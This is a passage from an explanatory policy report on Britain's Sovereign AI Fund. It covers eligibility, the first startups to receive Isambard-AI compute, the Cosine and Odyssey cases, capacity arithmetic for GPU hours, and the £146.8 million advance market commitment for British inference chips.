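A startup with a parent company in Delaware and 20 researchers in Bristol could apply to the Fund, and its UK subsidiary could apply for Rapid Access. A startup with British owners and a London address that does all its research in Lisbon would fail the Fund's test, and could use Rapid Access only for a project it carried out in Britain.

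None of these published tests covers ownership, headquarters location or a promise to stay in the UK. Such conditions could still appear in a firm's individual agreement. The Fund has published full competition guidance for its procurement and grant schemes, but the compute offer seems to have only a short summary on the Fund's website.

The Fund's grants for datasets and automated laboratories have similar rules. Sovereign AI (2026) requires the lead applicant to be a UK-registered organisation and the project to be in the UK, but allows foreign organisations to join as partners. The International Trade Administration, the US agency that promotes American exports, has advertised these grants to American companies.

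### How the Fund chooses among eligible firms

The Fund judges startups that pass the eligibility test on their strategic relevance, growth prospects, technical quality and need for compute. The UK government gave some idea of what these criteria mean when it announced the first awards in April. For strategic relevance, it looked for fields in which Britain already had "real structural advantages", such as the life sciences. For need, it looked for companies held back mainly by a shortage of large-scale computing. The need criterion counts against the many AI startups that build products on somebody else's model, even if their prospects are good.

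The growth and need criteria can conflict. A startup with excellent growth prospects can often raise enough money to rent chips, while one that can't afford them may be in that position because investors doubt it will grow. The Fund has not published scores or weights, so applicants can't tell how it settles such cases.

Applicants also have to fit one of the Fund's priority fields. For compute, these are:

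- compute efficiency
- next-generation models
- health and life sciences
- scientific discovery
- trust and assurance
- "dual-use" systems, which have both civilian and military uses

The Fund's lists are not entirely consistent. The grants notice has "Defence and National Security" where the compute offer has dual-use systems, which is a small difference. But Sovereign AI's home page also names physical and industrial AI, such as robotics, as a priority, and the compute list does not include it. A robotics startup might still qualify under next-generation models or dual-use systems.

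A startup can work in a priority field without having a good case for compute. Sovereign AI's *Request for Founders* asks for startups that build tools to test AI models, monitor AI agents and help firms comply with regulations. Many of these tools need relatively little processing power, so their makers may be better suited to the Fund's investment or to its procurement scheme, which offers up to £180 million of government contracts to UK-registered small and medium-sized firms.

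The Fund expects firms to comply with UK copyright law. They already have to, but the reminder is useful for anyone planning to train on Isambard-AI. Copying a protected work in Britain generally requires permission, and the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 exempts text and data mining only for non-commercial research. A startup training a commercial model on a British machine would therefore need licences, its own data or material that is free to use. This is likely to be a bigger problem for firms that train on text or video than for those that generate their own laboratory data.

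### The first recipients

Six companies received computing time in April 2026: Prima Mente, Twig Bio, Doubleword, Cursive, Odyssey and Cosine. Ministers presented them all as British, but in the announcement they gave the headquarters of only one company, Callosum, which received investment rather than computing time. They did not publish how many GPU hours each firm received.

Prima Mente and Twig Bio both build foundation models for biology. A foundation model is a large, general model that developers can adapt to many tasks. Prima Mente trains its models on DNA and on the chemical changes that help switch genes on and off, to study brain diseases such as Alzheimer's and Parkinson's. It works with Oxford, Imperial College London and the University of Edinburgh. In June, Hazell of the Isambard-AI team reported that Prima Mente was using its allocation to build these models and was also studying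 ALS, a form of motor neurone disease. This confirms the work had begun, but it is not yet a medical result.

Twig Bio, in London, designs microbes that make ingredients for industry. Its model, CANOPY, is meant to predict which genetic changes will make a microbial strain more productive, so that the company can build and test fewer strains. Twig's automated laboratory produced the training data. According to the UK government, CANOPY was already a validated prototype in April, and the computing time was for scaling it up to industrial use.

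Doubleword, also in London, sells software that makes trained AI models cheaper to run. Its customers include regulated businesses that want to run models on their own secure systems instead of a foreign cloud. Hazell reported that, in early results, Doubleword was running inference on Isambard-AI at 90 to 95 per cent lower cost than other leading providers, with 70 times faster "cold starts" (loading a model onto chips before it can answer its first request).

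These figures presumably came from Doubleword and are hard to interpret. Hazell did not name the models or the competing providers, or explain how Doubleword priced its use of Isambard-AI. The startup gets its GPU hours free, so a comparison with commercial prices would be misleading unless it included a realistic charge for the hardware. The loading times depend less on price, but a 70-fold gain would mean much less if the system used for comparison was slow.

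Cursive is developing AI agents that keep learning from the work they do, whereas most models learn only while their developer is training them. Senior researchers from Google DeepMind founded the company, and one of them, Talfan Evans, said access to the supercomputers would let it test new ideas at scale. Cursive's work is closer to basic research than Doubleword's, so it will probably take longer to tell whether the computing time was put to good use.

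Ineffable Intelligence, a later recipient, was not on the April list. David Silver, another former DeepMind researcher, founded it in London to work on reinforcement learning, in which an AI system improves by trial and error. Nvidia's *How the UK Is Turning Sovereign AI Ambition Into Action* lists it among the Fund's first recipients and mentions a collaboration between Nvidia and Ineffable on computing infrastructure. Nvidia supplied the chips in Isambard-AI, so it has an interest in publicising the machine's users. Hazell also says Ineffable is building on UK infrastructure but does not give the size of its award.

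### Cosine and Lumen Sovereign

Of the April recipients, Cosine has the most specific plan, which makes it the easiest to check. Alistair Pullen and Yang Li founded the London company in 2022, according to Tech.eu's *Cosine goes from benchmark leader to cornerstone of UK sovereign AI strategy* (2026). It makes AI agents that write software, including in old languages such as COBOL and Ada that banks and defence companies still use. A Financial Times summary on Cosine's *Newsroom* page lists about 30 employees and $15 million raised, both tiny for a company that wants to offer an alternative to OpenAI and Anthropic.

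Cosine is using its allocation to build Lumen Sovereign, which it calls Britain's first sovereign frontier model. A frontier model is one close to the best available, so the description is an ambition until Cosine releases the model and others can test it. Customers would be able to run it on their own computers without an internet connection. Cosine expects them to use it for software engineering, cybersecurity tests, money-laundering investigations and clinical trials.

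On the day of Starmer's speech, Cosine announced that BT, HSBC, BAE Systems and other large organisations had joined a coalition to help design the model. They signed memoranda of understanding to help define its uses, security requirements and governance standards. Tech.eu's *Cosine secures industry backing for Britain's first sovereign frontier model* (2026) describes this as participation in the design phase, so the agreements are evidence of interest but not of sales.

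Cosine seems certain to miss its original target of having the model ready for deployment by the end of 2026, though probably not by much. It gave that date in June and repeated it in July in *Shaping UK Sovereign AI* (2026). By November, its *Sovereign AI you control* gave the first quarter of 2027 instead. Cosine's current roadmap, *The Sovereign Frontier Model*, schedules early access for coalition members in the last quarter of 2026 and a commercial launch in the first quarter of 2027. Cosine could argue that early access counts as readiness, but as of early December it doesn't appear to have announced that early access had begun.

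It is less clear how much of Lumen Sovereign will be new. Cosine's *Building Lumen Sovereign* (2026) says the company will take a "known-good" design and "upcycle" it. Lumen Sovereign will be a mixture-of-experts model, which contains many smaller networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them at a time. Cosine plans for 1 trillion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), with about 49 billion active at each step.

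Upcycling usually means copying parts of a trained model to make a larger one, then training the result further. Cosine also refers to "continual pre-training", which usually starts from a trained model too. But Tech.eu reported that Cosine would use its own data at every stage of training and would not adapt an existing open-source model. Both accounts could be true if Cosine is enlarging a model it trained itself, or if it is copying only the design. Cosine did not name the model in its June announcement.

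Cosine is unlikely to be training its model from scratch, because it planned to use 500,000 GPU hours, enough to run 500 chips for about six weeks. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported using about 2.8 million GPU hours on chips of the same generation to train its V3 model in 2024, and that model has only 37 billion active parameters. Cosine may have found more efficient methods since then, but it would need very large gains to train a bigger model from scratch with less than a fifth of the GPU hours.

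According to Cosine's *Lumen Outpost* (2026), the company's existing coding model is a fine-tuned version of Kimi-K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, which means Cosine gave a finished model a comparatively small amount of extra training. This does not show that Lumen Sovereign has the same origin, but a defence customer would have good reason to ask whether it does.

If Lumen Sovereign were built on a foreign model, a British bank could still run it on its own machines, and no supplier abroad could switch it off. But the word "sovereign" would be less accurate, and customers would rely on another developer's choice of training data. Using a foreign model would also complicate the Fund's position on copyright, because Cosine could follow British law on Isambard-AI and still inherit a model trained under different rules.

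### Odyssey and the meaning of "homegrown"

Ministers describe the Fund as a bet on "homegrown" AI founders. Odyssey partly fits that description. Its two founders, Oliver Cameron and Jeff Hawke, are British AI researchers, and ministers said that it "maintains a significant UK team and research presence alongside its California operations". Odyssey builds world models, which learn how a scene changes over time and can simulate what might happen next. The UK government sees uses for them in defence, autonomous machines and simulation.

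That wording suggests Britain is the second site. Cameron, the chief executive, reportedly works from Palo Alto, while Hawke, the chief technology officer, is in London. If "homegrown" refers to the founders' origins, Odyssey qualifies easily. It also appears to meet the Fund's test of substantive British research, but it would probably fail a test based on where its leaders make decisions.

The government's case for the Fund is therefore hard to apply to Odyssey. In April the government said early support would keep "expertise, decision making and economic value at home". Time on a British supercomputer may well strengthen Odyssey's London research team, which would help keep expertise in Britain. But it gives Britain little say over decisions made in California, and how much economic value stays in Britain will depend on where Odyssey expands and who owns its shares.

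There is still a reasonable case for the award. British founders often move to the United States for capital and customers, and if the Fund rejected them all, it would lose the chance to bring some of their work back. Odyssey could presumably rent chips in America, so free computing time in Bristol gives it a reason to do more research in Britain. But the state needs to know whether the company did more there as a result, and ministers have not published a target for Odyssey's British jobs or spending.

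Odyssey may not be unusual, since American holding companies reportedly own two other startups the Fund has supported. Founders often set up an American parent because American venture capital firms are used to investing in one, and doing so doesn't require moving any researchers. A ban on foreign parents would therefore exclude some firms that do nearly all their work in Britain, and would still admit British-owned firms that plan to leave.

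The Fund instead offers to pay the legal fees of any startup it works with that wants to restructure as a UK limited company, according to *Sovereign AI Fund*, a briefing by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The offer suggests that the Fund would prefer a British parent company but does not require one. It probably helps young companies most, since changing the parent can also create tax bills and require existing investors' consent.

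In practice, "homegrown" seems to mean that a company does serious AI research in Britain and has a plausible connection to the country. This test is sensible for a programme meant to attract research, but weak for one that promises national control.

### If a supported firm moves or is sold

Starmer wanted Britain's AI companies to "start here, scale here and stay here", City AM's *Britain's first sovereign AI model secures blue-chip backing* reported. The Fund wants founders to start and scale in Britain and "win globally", according to Sovereign AI's *Building Britain's AI Future*. The published compute rules are closer to the Fund's position because they don't require companies to stay.

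A company must carry out its AIRR project in the UK, but no published AIRR rule prevents it from moving abroad afterwards. It could take its trained model, the main product of its computing time, with it, because a model is a set of files. At one byte per parameter, a model the size of Lumen Sovereign would take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

Stricter terms may apply to companies in which the Fund buys shares. In April, *State capital meets supercomputing*, a briefing by the law firm Bristows, noted that other national investment funds often ask companies to keep their research in the country, but that it was not yet clear whether this one would. Sovereign AI's *Frequently asked questions* distinguishes portfolio companies from compute recipients, and its questions about relocation and requirements to stay in the UK concern investment. A firm that receives only computing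 time may therefore face lighter conditions, or none.

The difference also affects what taxpayers would get from a sale. Suppose the Fund pays £5 million for 5 per cent of a startup, and an American company later buys the startup for £400 million. If the Fund still has its 5 per cent, it receives £20 million. If the Fund had instead given the startup a million GPU hours, worth £4 million at an illustrative £4 an hour, it would receive nothing from the sale unless it had also invested.

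The right of first refusal on later funding rounds is meant to reduce this risk. Mishcon de Reya counts five such agreements, and its descriptions of the companies' work appear to match Prima Mente, Cosine and Cursive. But a foreign buyer could acquire a startup before its next round, and the right would be of no use unless the unpublished agreements also cover a sale.

Ministers can also use the National Security and Investment Act 2021 to block a takeover, or attach conditions to it, if it threatens national security. A bid for Cosine, which sells to defence companies, would be an obvious case to examine. The Act does not let ministers stop a sale merely because jobs or profits would go abroad. It also would not apply if Odyssey hired its next 50 researchers in California, since that is not a takeover.

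The Fund could require companies to repay the value of their computing time if they left within, say, five years. That would be easy to enforce against a struggling startup but would hardly deter a rich buyer, for whom £4 million might be about 1 per cent of the price. A promise to keep a certain number of researchers in Britain would be closer to what the government wants, but it might put off other investors, who would worry that the company would be harder to sell.

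Some British firms keep much of their work in the UK after foreign companies buy them. Sovereign AI's *From investment to sovereignty* names DeepMind and Arm, the Cambridge chip designer, as standout British successes. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and the Japanese group SoftBank bought Arm in 2016. DeepMind and Arm still employ many researchers and engineers in Britain, and former DeepMind staff founded Cursive and Ineffable. But Google, not the British government, now decides how much of DeepMind's research stays in London.

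## Is there enough computing time for the firms that want it?

In the spring of 2026, startups asked for far more public computing time than the state had set aside for them. The Sovereign AI Fund received over 200 applications in three months, for more than 67 million GPU hours in total. Sovereign AI reported these figures in June, when it announced that it would double the AIRR time reserved for startups the Fund supports.

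The average application was for about 335,000 GPU hours, a third of the maximum award and enough to run 38 GPUs for a year. Planned uses included frontier models, drug discovery, cybersecurity tools and new kinds of computing infrastructure.

### How far the reserved time goes

The startup awards are for time on Isambard-AI, according to the University of Bristol. The machine's 5,448 chips can supply at most 47.7 million GPU hours a year if they run nonstop. Meeting every request from the Fund's applicants would take the whole machine about 17 months.

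Reports in March 2026 put the share of Isambard-AI available to the Fund's startups at only 10 per cent of capacity. That is about 4.8 million GPU hours a year. Digital Watch valued this access at about £20 million a year, which works out at about £4.20 per GPU hour.

| | Before the doubling | After the doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Isambard-AI | 10% | 20% |
| GPU hours a year | 4.8 million | 9.5 million |
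| Chips, if running all year | 545 | 1,090 |
| Value at £4.20 an hour | £20 million | £40 million |
| Full awards of 1 million hours | 4 or 5 | 9 or 10 |
| Hours requested for each hour available | 14 | 7 |

The 10 per cent figure is the least well-supported number in this calculation, because neither Sovereign AI's June announcement nor the April press release on the first awards includes it. The government said in April that the Fund would allocate compute worth "tens of millions of pounds" over the year, which is consistent with £20 million before the doubling or £40 million after it. If the 10 per cent also covered Dawn, the original share would have been about 5.7 million hours, worth £3.50 each.

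On these figures, the original share was too small almost from the start. Five full awards would have used it up, and the Fund chose six companies in April while talking to about 30 more. Not all six received the maximum, since Cosine planned to use 500,000 hours, but if they averaged 500,000 each, they took 3 million of the first year's 4.8 million hours.

The doubled share would cover about 28 requests of average size, out of more than 200. Sovereign AI had always described the offer as for "a small number of strategically significant AI companies". The Fund was still giving out computing time in November, when it backed Potential Sciences, a startup that uses AI to design medicines (Cabinet Office, *Sovereign AI puts cash and compute behind UK startup*, 2026).

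The calculation assumes that Isambard-AI is busy every hour of the year. No supercomputer is, because operators have to carry out maintenance and large jobs leave gaps between them. If Isambard-AI did useful work 90 per cent of the time, the doubled share would fall to 8.6 million hours. The calculation also leaves out Zenith, which could meet some of the demand.

If the applicants wanted to spread their 67 million hours over two years, the doubled share would provide 19 million hours in that time. That would still cover less than a third of the requests.

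The doubled share would have been enough only if applicants had asked, on average, for seven times what they needed. They had good reason to ask for too much, because the hours were free, and a founder who expected the Fund to cut every request might well have asked for double. Some of the 200 would also have failed the eligibility test. But requests may have understated demand in some cases, because no startup could ask for more than 1 million hours.

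Even a startup that wins a full award may have to wait to use it. Training runs usually need many chips at once, and a firm that wanted to use its million hours in six weeks would need about 1,000 chips, almost all of the doubled share. The Fund can therefore support nine or ten large training projects a year only if they take turns, or if Isambard-AI's operators let startups exceed their share at busy times and use less later.

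### Where more hours could come from

The promised cloud credits could make more difference than the doubling. Without VAT, the £250 million contract would be worth about £208 million. At £4.20 an hour, that would buy about 50 million GPU hours, slightly more than Isambard-AI can supply in a year. This is an upper limit, because the contract has other costs besides computing and startups would have to share the hours. The UK government's July pilot could pay for at most about 1.9 million hours.

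At the same price, all 67 million hours would cost about £280 million, more than half of the Sovereign AI Fund's entire £500 million.

Better software could also get more work out of the existing chips. One of the first four challenges in Sovereign AI's procurement scheme is to supply hardware or software that makes public computing more efficient, to help expand the AIRR. A 10 per cent improvement across Isambard-AI would add the equivalent of 4.8 million hours a year, as much as the startups' original share. Doubleword and Callosum both work on efficiency, so some of the firms the Fund supports could increase the computing time available to the others.

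### What a million GPU hours can train

Developers measure the size of a training run by the number of calculations, or operations, it takes. Isambard-AI's advertised speed of 21 AI exaFLOPS is nearly 4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second for each chip (a 4 followed by 15 zeros). Real training runs are much slower because they mostly use more precise arithmetic than the advertised figure is based on, and because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. A reasonable estimate for a well-run project is about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second per chip, a tenth of the advertised speed.

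A million GPU hours is 3.6 billion seconds of work by one chip. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, that comes to about 1.4 × 10²⁴ operations.

As a rule of thumb, developers often estimate that training a model takes about six operations per parameter for each token of data (a word or part of one). A language model with 7 billion parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens, would need 4.2 × 10²³ operations, or about 30 per cent of a full award. A startup could instead use the whole award to train a model with 110 billion parameters on about 2.2 trillion tokens.

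| Training run | Operations | Full awards needed |
|---|---|---|
| Language model with 7 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens | 4.2 × 10²³ | 0.3 |
| ESM3, a protein model (2024) | About 10²⁴ | 0.7 |
| DeepSeek V3 (2024) | About 3 × 10²⁴ | 2 to 3 |
| Threshold for a "frontier model" in California's 2025 AI safety law | 10²⁶ | 70 |
| Grok 4 (2025), as estimated by Epoch AI | About 5 × 10²⁶ | 350 |

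These figures exclude failed runs and the smaller experiments that developers do before the main run. A sensible team would reserve a good part of its award for both.

For specialist models, a million hours is still a lot. The American company EvolutionaryScale used about 10²⁴ operations to train ESM3, one of the largest protein models of its time. Prima Mente or Twig Bio could therefore train a biological model on a similar scale with a single award. In fields like theirs, a shortage of good data may limit firms more than the number of chips. A firm that only fine-tunes a finished model probably doesn't need a full award.

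Isambard-AI does not have enough computing time for a startup that wants to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing, estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4 in 2025. Isambard-AI would need more than seven years to do that, even with every chip working on nothing else. In one year the whole machine could perform about 7 × 10²⁵ operations, which is below the threshold at which California's law classes a model as "frontier".

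The comparison with the best models of 2026 is less exact, because the leading companies generally don't publish how much computing they use for training. Training budgets had been growing quickly for years, so the Grok 4 estimate is probably too low for the newest models. More efficient methods help small companies, but large companies can use them too.

The awards can still help firms building general models. Cursive, for instance, can test its ideas on models far smaller than the ones it hopes to sell. But if the tests succeed, Cursive will need much more computing than the AIRR can offer, and will have to raise the money for it.

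### Who gives up time for the startups

The doubling added no chips to Isambard-AI, so if the startups' share rose from 10 to 20 per cent, everyone else lost about 4.8 million hours a year. That is 60 per cent of the roughly 8 million hours offered in the UK government's AI open access call. It would also cover about 240 Rapid Access awards of the maximum size, so the policy favours a few large users over many small ones.

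Universities have the most to lose. An evaluation by the consultancy London Economics, reported in *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026), found that 43 universities ran 414 AIRR projects during the early period. About two-fifths of all users told the evaluators that access had led to new innovations, products or services. Users have a reason to praise free computing, but the number of projects shows how many research groups depend on the machines.

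The AI Security Institute also has guaranteed time. Hazell mentions that it used Isambard-AI to study data poisoning with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. In data poisoning, an attacker plants material in a model's training data to make the model misbehave. Such work would be hard to postpone if the institute needed to test a dangerous new model quickly, which is probably one reason officials kept the right to pause other users' projects.

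Open-source developers, who publish their models or code for others to use, may add to demand. Three days after Starmer's speech, Saran (2026) reported in *Government aims to make UK top spot for open source AI* that Narayan had announced funding for these developers' access to computing. If they use the AIRR rather than commercial clouds, they will compete with its other users for the same hours.

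The doubling affects other users only to the extent that they would have used the time. London Economics found that the AIRR had enough capacity to meet demand in the period it studied, so an extra 10 per cent for startups might have made very little difference to researchers then. By the end of the evaluation, however, it saw signs that capacity was starting to constrain demand, particularly as the Sovereign AI Fund gave out more time. From then on, each extra hour for a startup probably meant a longer wait or a smaller award for somebody else.

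Startups may also find it easier than academics to get computing time elsewhere. A second consultancy, Technopolis, surveyed users of advanced computing for BIST. Salmon reports that the survey found industry used commercial clouds heavily, while national facilities provided just under a third of the computing that academics used. A company that misses out on public computing time can try to raise money and rent chips, while a university group usually has to wait for its next grant. But most grants last for years, and a startup that has to wait six months for a training run may run out of cash in that time.

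Technopolis also estimated total British demand, but its figures are hard to believe. It put current use at 33 to 40 billion GPU hours a year, with national programmes meeting about 15 per cent of demand. Fifteen per cent of 33 billion is about 5 billion hours, roughly 100 times what Isambard-AI could supply in a year. Technopolis warned that its survey probably overrepresented users of national facilities. That might have inflated the 15 per cent figure, but it is unlikely to explain an error this large. The forecast of 1.1 trillion hours by 2031 starts from the same total, so it is a poor guide to how many chips the country needs.

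### Private computing in Britain

Isambard-AI and Dawn together draw about 10 megawatts. Private companies are planning single sites in Britain that are much larger, and Nebius expects to reach 65 megawatts in 2027. BT and Nscale, a British cloud company, are also building what they call sovereign AI data centres at three existing BT sites, according to Hazell.

The consultancy Barbour ABI counted 173 planned data centre projects in September 2026, with a total capacity of more than 14 gigawatts, according to ServerNews' *173 проекта на 14 ГВт* (2026). That is about 1,400 times the power of the two public machines. But many may never open, and those that do won't all contain AI chips, since data centres also run websites, company databases and other ordinary services.

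Nscale's largest project is a plan to build the country's biggest AI supercomputer, at a site that would start at 50 megawatts and could grow to 90. It may have to wait until the 2030s for enough electricity, according to Euronews' *UK's biggest AI supercomputer may have to wait until 2030s* (2026). Cawley (2026), in *Nvidia-backed Neocloud Nscale faces years of delay*, attributes the problem to the grid. The AIRR's next supercomputer will need 20 to 30 megawatts, so its host will have to solve the same problem on a smaller scale.

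New sites are in short supply, but Alexander (2026), in *Inside the reality of Britain’s data centre boom*, mapped the industry and found that much of the existing capacity was unused. Unused capacity can mean empty space or spare electricity, and a startup can't train a model on either until somebody installs the chips. Alexander also found that American technology giants were taking over the sector. These companies may want many of the new chips for their own services.

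For most startups, price is probably a bigger obstacle than the amount of private computing in the country. An average request of 335,000 hours would cost about £1.4 million at £4.20 an hour. A company that had just raised £20 million could pay that for a training run central to its product, but one that had raised £2 million could not, even if more data centres opened nearby.

### The largest machines abroad

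Isambard-AI fell from eleventh to fifteenth place on the TOP500 list in the year to November 2026, and Dawn fell from 92nd to 117th, according to Salmon. The list overstates Britain's position in AI computing because it includes only machines that their owners submit and ranks them on high-precision calculations. Many of the largest private AI systems do not appear on it.

State of AI's *Compute Index* includes private systems and counts their chips. The table below uses its mid-2026 figures for machines with Nvidia's Hopper GPUs, the same generation as those in Isambard-AI. It shows how long each machine would take to supply the computing time in one full award, and all the time the Fund's applicants requested.

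| Machine | Chips | Time to use 1 million GPU hours | Time to use 67 million GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI, Bristol | 5,448 | 8 days | 17 months |
| Alps, Switzerland | 10,752 | 4 days | 9 months |
| JUPITER, Germany | 23,536 | 2 days | 4 months |
| Meta, two clusters combined | 49,152 | 20 hours | 8 weeks |
| Colossus 1, SpaceX | 200,000 | 5 hours | 2 weeks |

SpaceX's AI division could use up a British startup's maximum award of computing time in one morning. The actual gap is larger, because this comparison covers only one generation of chips and the biggest AI companies have since bought large numbers of newer, faster ones.

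Alps and JUPITER are fairer comparisons, since both are public machines that serve researchers. JUPITER, in Germany, has more than four times as many chips as Isambard-AI. Alps has about twice as many, though Switzerland's population is much smaller than Britain's. The European Union is setting up 19 "AI factories" to give researchers, startups and other small firms computing time, much as the AIRR does. Each can have up to the equivalent of 25,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to interface, a European think tank. The European Commission has also proposed five "gigafactories" for training frontier models, each with at least 100,000 chips.

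Mistral, the French AI company, has chosen to control its own computing. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in July that the company is fitting out a site near Paris with 13,800 of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips and 44 megawatts of capacity, and wants 200 megawatts across Europe by the end of 2027. The Paris site alone will have two and a half times as many chips as Isambard-AI, which firms have to share with 43 universities, and each chip will be considerably faster.

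## How does the state buy chips from British startups?

On 6 December 2026, ministers announced contracts worth £146.8 million with three British chip designers, Fractile, OLIX and Lumai. The builders of Isambard-AI could buy finished chips from Nvidia, but these firms are still bringing their products to market. The government therefore used an advance market commitment (AMC), a binding promise to buy a product if it meets a specification agreed beforehand.

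### How an advance market commitment works

A chip designer spends heavily before it has anything to sell, because it has to simulate the design, pay a factory to make samples, find the faults and write the software customers will need. Big customers hesitate to order from a company that has never supplied anyone, and the lack of customers makes investors hesitate to fund it. An AMC gives the company its first order while the product is still in development.

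Suppose it costs £40 million to finish a chip, and the chip has an even chance of working. If it works, the company expects to make £60 million from private customers, before deducting the £40 million. The expected return is £30 million, less than the cost, so a sensible investor wouldn't fund it. If the state promises an order that would bring in another £30 million of profit, the expected return rises to £45 million and the project is worth funding. If the chip fails, the state pays nothing and the investors lose their £40 million.

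The specification protects the state from having to buy useless hardware. For an inference chip, it might set a minimum speed and a maximum cost for running a particular AI model. A good specification lets the company choose the design, because officials can't know in advance which one will work best.

The company needs the promise to be binding because it can't get its £40 million back once it has spent it, and a buyer who was still free to back out could then demand a much lower price.

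Paying before delivery moves some of the risk to taxpayers. If the state in this example paid £20 million at the start and the chip failed, it would lose that money unless the contract let it claim a refund.

### The vaccine model

*UK government will buy tech to boost AI sector* (Smyth and Heikkilä, 2025) reported that the government had modelled its chip promise on how it bought COVID vaccines. But vaccine buyers have used more than one kind of contract, and these differ in who pays if a vaccine fails.

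In 2009, Britain, several other governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion for vaccines against pneumococcal disease in poor countries. To sell to the fund, manufacturers had to meet a published specification that covered, among other things, the strains of bacteria and the dosing schedule.

In 2020, Britain cared more about speed, so it ordered vaccines from seven developers before its regulator had approved any of them, and paid partly in advance. Three of the seven supplied almost all the doses used in Britain. The government accepted that some orders would probably not produce a usable vaccine, because the alternative was to wait for trial results before expanding production.

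The chip promise of November 2025 looked more like the 2009 version, despite the comparison with COVID. Narayan told the House of Lords committee that the state would buy chips once companies had reached a performance benchmark, subject to due diligence. On those terms, a company and its investors carry the technical risk. But Smyth and Heikkilä mentioned "guaranteed payments", which could mean a fixed price on delivery or payments before it. Ministers do not appear to have published the payment terms of the December contracts, so it is unclear how much taxpayers would lose if a chip failed.

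Officials don't seem to have published the benchmark either. A medicines regulator decides whether a vaccine works, using familiar kinds of trials. AI chips have no such regulator, so officials have to choose the test themselves. The choice matters a lot because a chip might answer short questions quickly but struggle with long documents, or serve one user very fast but a thousand users expensively.

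Rival chips also keep improving. If a British chip did twice as much work per pound as the best GPU on sale in December 2026, and GPUs improved by 50 per cent a year, the British chip's lead would shrink to about 20 per cent by early 2028. The contract could require the chip to beat whatever GPUs were on sale at delivery, but then the company wouldn't know what it had to achieve, and the promise would be worth less to its investors.

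The size of the order matters less for chips than it did for pneumococcal vaccines. Poor countries could not have paid the vaccine manufacturers enough by themselves, so the fund had to provide much of the market. AI chips already have an enormous market, and a startup mainly needs a first customer. Liz Kendall, then the technology secretary, acknowledged in 2025 that £100 million "sounds small", but the government expects most of the value to come later, if a successful public installation persuades large data centre companies to buy.

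### The two chip purchases

The advance market commitment (AMC) is the smaller of the two purchases in the £400 million chip budget. Ministers promised it in November 2025. In the Hardware Plan, they raised it to £150 million and said they would award the money in the summer of 2026, but they announced the winners in December.

No company could rely on the government's promise in its first year, because it was for "up to" £100 million, had conditions attached, and had not yet led to a signed contract with anyone. Lumai welcomed the promise as "a significant signal of intent" in *UK Government backing marks a pivotal moment for next-generation AI hardware* (2025), but had to wait just over a year for an order.

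Fractile and OLIX raised well over £500 million between them from investors in 2026, before the government announced any contract. The prospect of a state order may have helped, but it can't have been the main reason to invest, because each company raised more than the whole AMC was worth.

The other £250 million is for what the Plan calls "additional specialised hardware". DSIT intends it for the second phase of the new supercomputer, which is due in the 2029–30 financial year and will include more inference hardware. The wording might also allow other kinds of product, such as Oriole's optical networking.

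Splitting the money lets the government learn from the first purchase before it makes the second, but it won't have long. The AMC chips are due to start running in early 2028. For the second batch to be running by March 2030, DSIT or its successor will probably have to choose suppliers in 2028 or early 2029, when users will have had the first chips for a year at most.

### What the state ordered in December

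The £146.8 million uses almost all of the AMC, leaving £3.2 million. The government does not appear to have published how the money is divided between the companies, the number of chips or the delivery dates. An equal split would give each company about £49 million.

| Company | Main offices | What it is developing | State shareholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractile | London and Bristol | Inference chips, with their software | Since November 2026 |
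| OLIX | London and Bristol | A family of inference chips that share the work | Since July 2026 |
| Lumai | Oxford | Processors that calculate with light | None announced |

The hardware is for the AI Research Resource (AIRR). According to DSIT's July notice, it will go into the first phase of the £750 million machine, so the companies have a little over a year to deliver it. Business Quarter's *Britain awards £146.8m in AI hardware contracts* (2026) reported that they "will supply equipment", but under an advance market commitment (AMC) the sale normally depends on the equipment meeting the specification.

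The UK government expects the contracts to create 450 jobs, or about £326,000 of public spending per job. That money should also buy computers for the state, so the figure is not purely the cost of creating a job. It is hard to know how many of the jobs are due to the contracts, because Fractile and OLIX had just raised large sums and would have spent part of that money on engineers anyway.

### How the three designs work

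All three companies are trying to make inference cheaper and faster than it is on GPUs. GPUs are good at arithmetic, but during inference they often wait for data.

A language model writes its answer one token at a time. For each token, the chip has to read essentially all of the model's parameters from memory. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 70 gigabytes at one byte each. The chips in Isambard-AI can read about 4,000 gigabytes a second, so one chip needs about 18 milliseconds per token. The arithmetic for that token takes less than a tenth of a millisecond, so with a single user the chip spends more than 99 per cent of its time waiting for data from memory.

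Operators get around this by serving many users at once, because the chip can read each parameter once and use it for all of them. That lowers the cost per answer but doesn't make any one answer arrive sooner. The delay matters more for AI agents, which may generate many thousands of tokens before finishing a task.

**Fractile** has tried to shorten the distance data travels between memory and processor. In 2024, it described a chip that does much of its arithmetic inside the memory, and claimed that this could run language models 100 times faster than Nvidia's GPUs at a tenth of the cost. It seems to have based those figures on simulations. The Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026) describes a broader approach in which Fractile develops chips, software and machine-learning methods together. That makes sense because software written for GPUs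 would probably not run well on such an unusual chip.

**OLIX** is designing several chips, each for a different part of inference. The Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI invests in UK startup reinventing AI chips* (2026) compares them to a factory production line but does not specify the stages. One natural division is between reading the user's request and writing the answer, both of which a GPU has to do reasonably well. A model can process all the words of a request together, which takes a lot of arithmetic, whereas writing the answer depends mostly on the chip's memory.

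One stage of a production line can hold up the others. If users send long documents and ask for one-line summaries, the chips that generate answers will be mostly idle. OLIX will need to balance the stages to suit the AIRR's users, whose work ranges from chatbots to protein models.

**Lumai** replaces some of the electronics with light. Most of the arithmetic in an AI model is multiplying numbers and adding up the results. In a typical optical processor of this type, the brightness of a beam represents a number. The beam passes through a pixel that dims it by a set amount, which multiplies the number. A lens then focuses many beams onto a detector, which adds them up. Thousands of these calculations can happen at once, in three dimensions rather than on a flat chip.

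Computing with light uses little energy, but converting electrical signals into light and back can use up much of the saving. Small errors in brightness also cause errors in the calculation. AI models tolerate some imprecision, but a fair test of Lumai's hardware would still have to check the quality of the answers as well as their speed.

### How much of this works yet?

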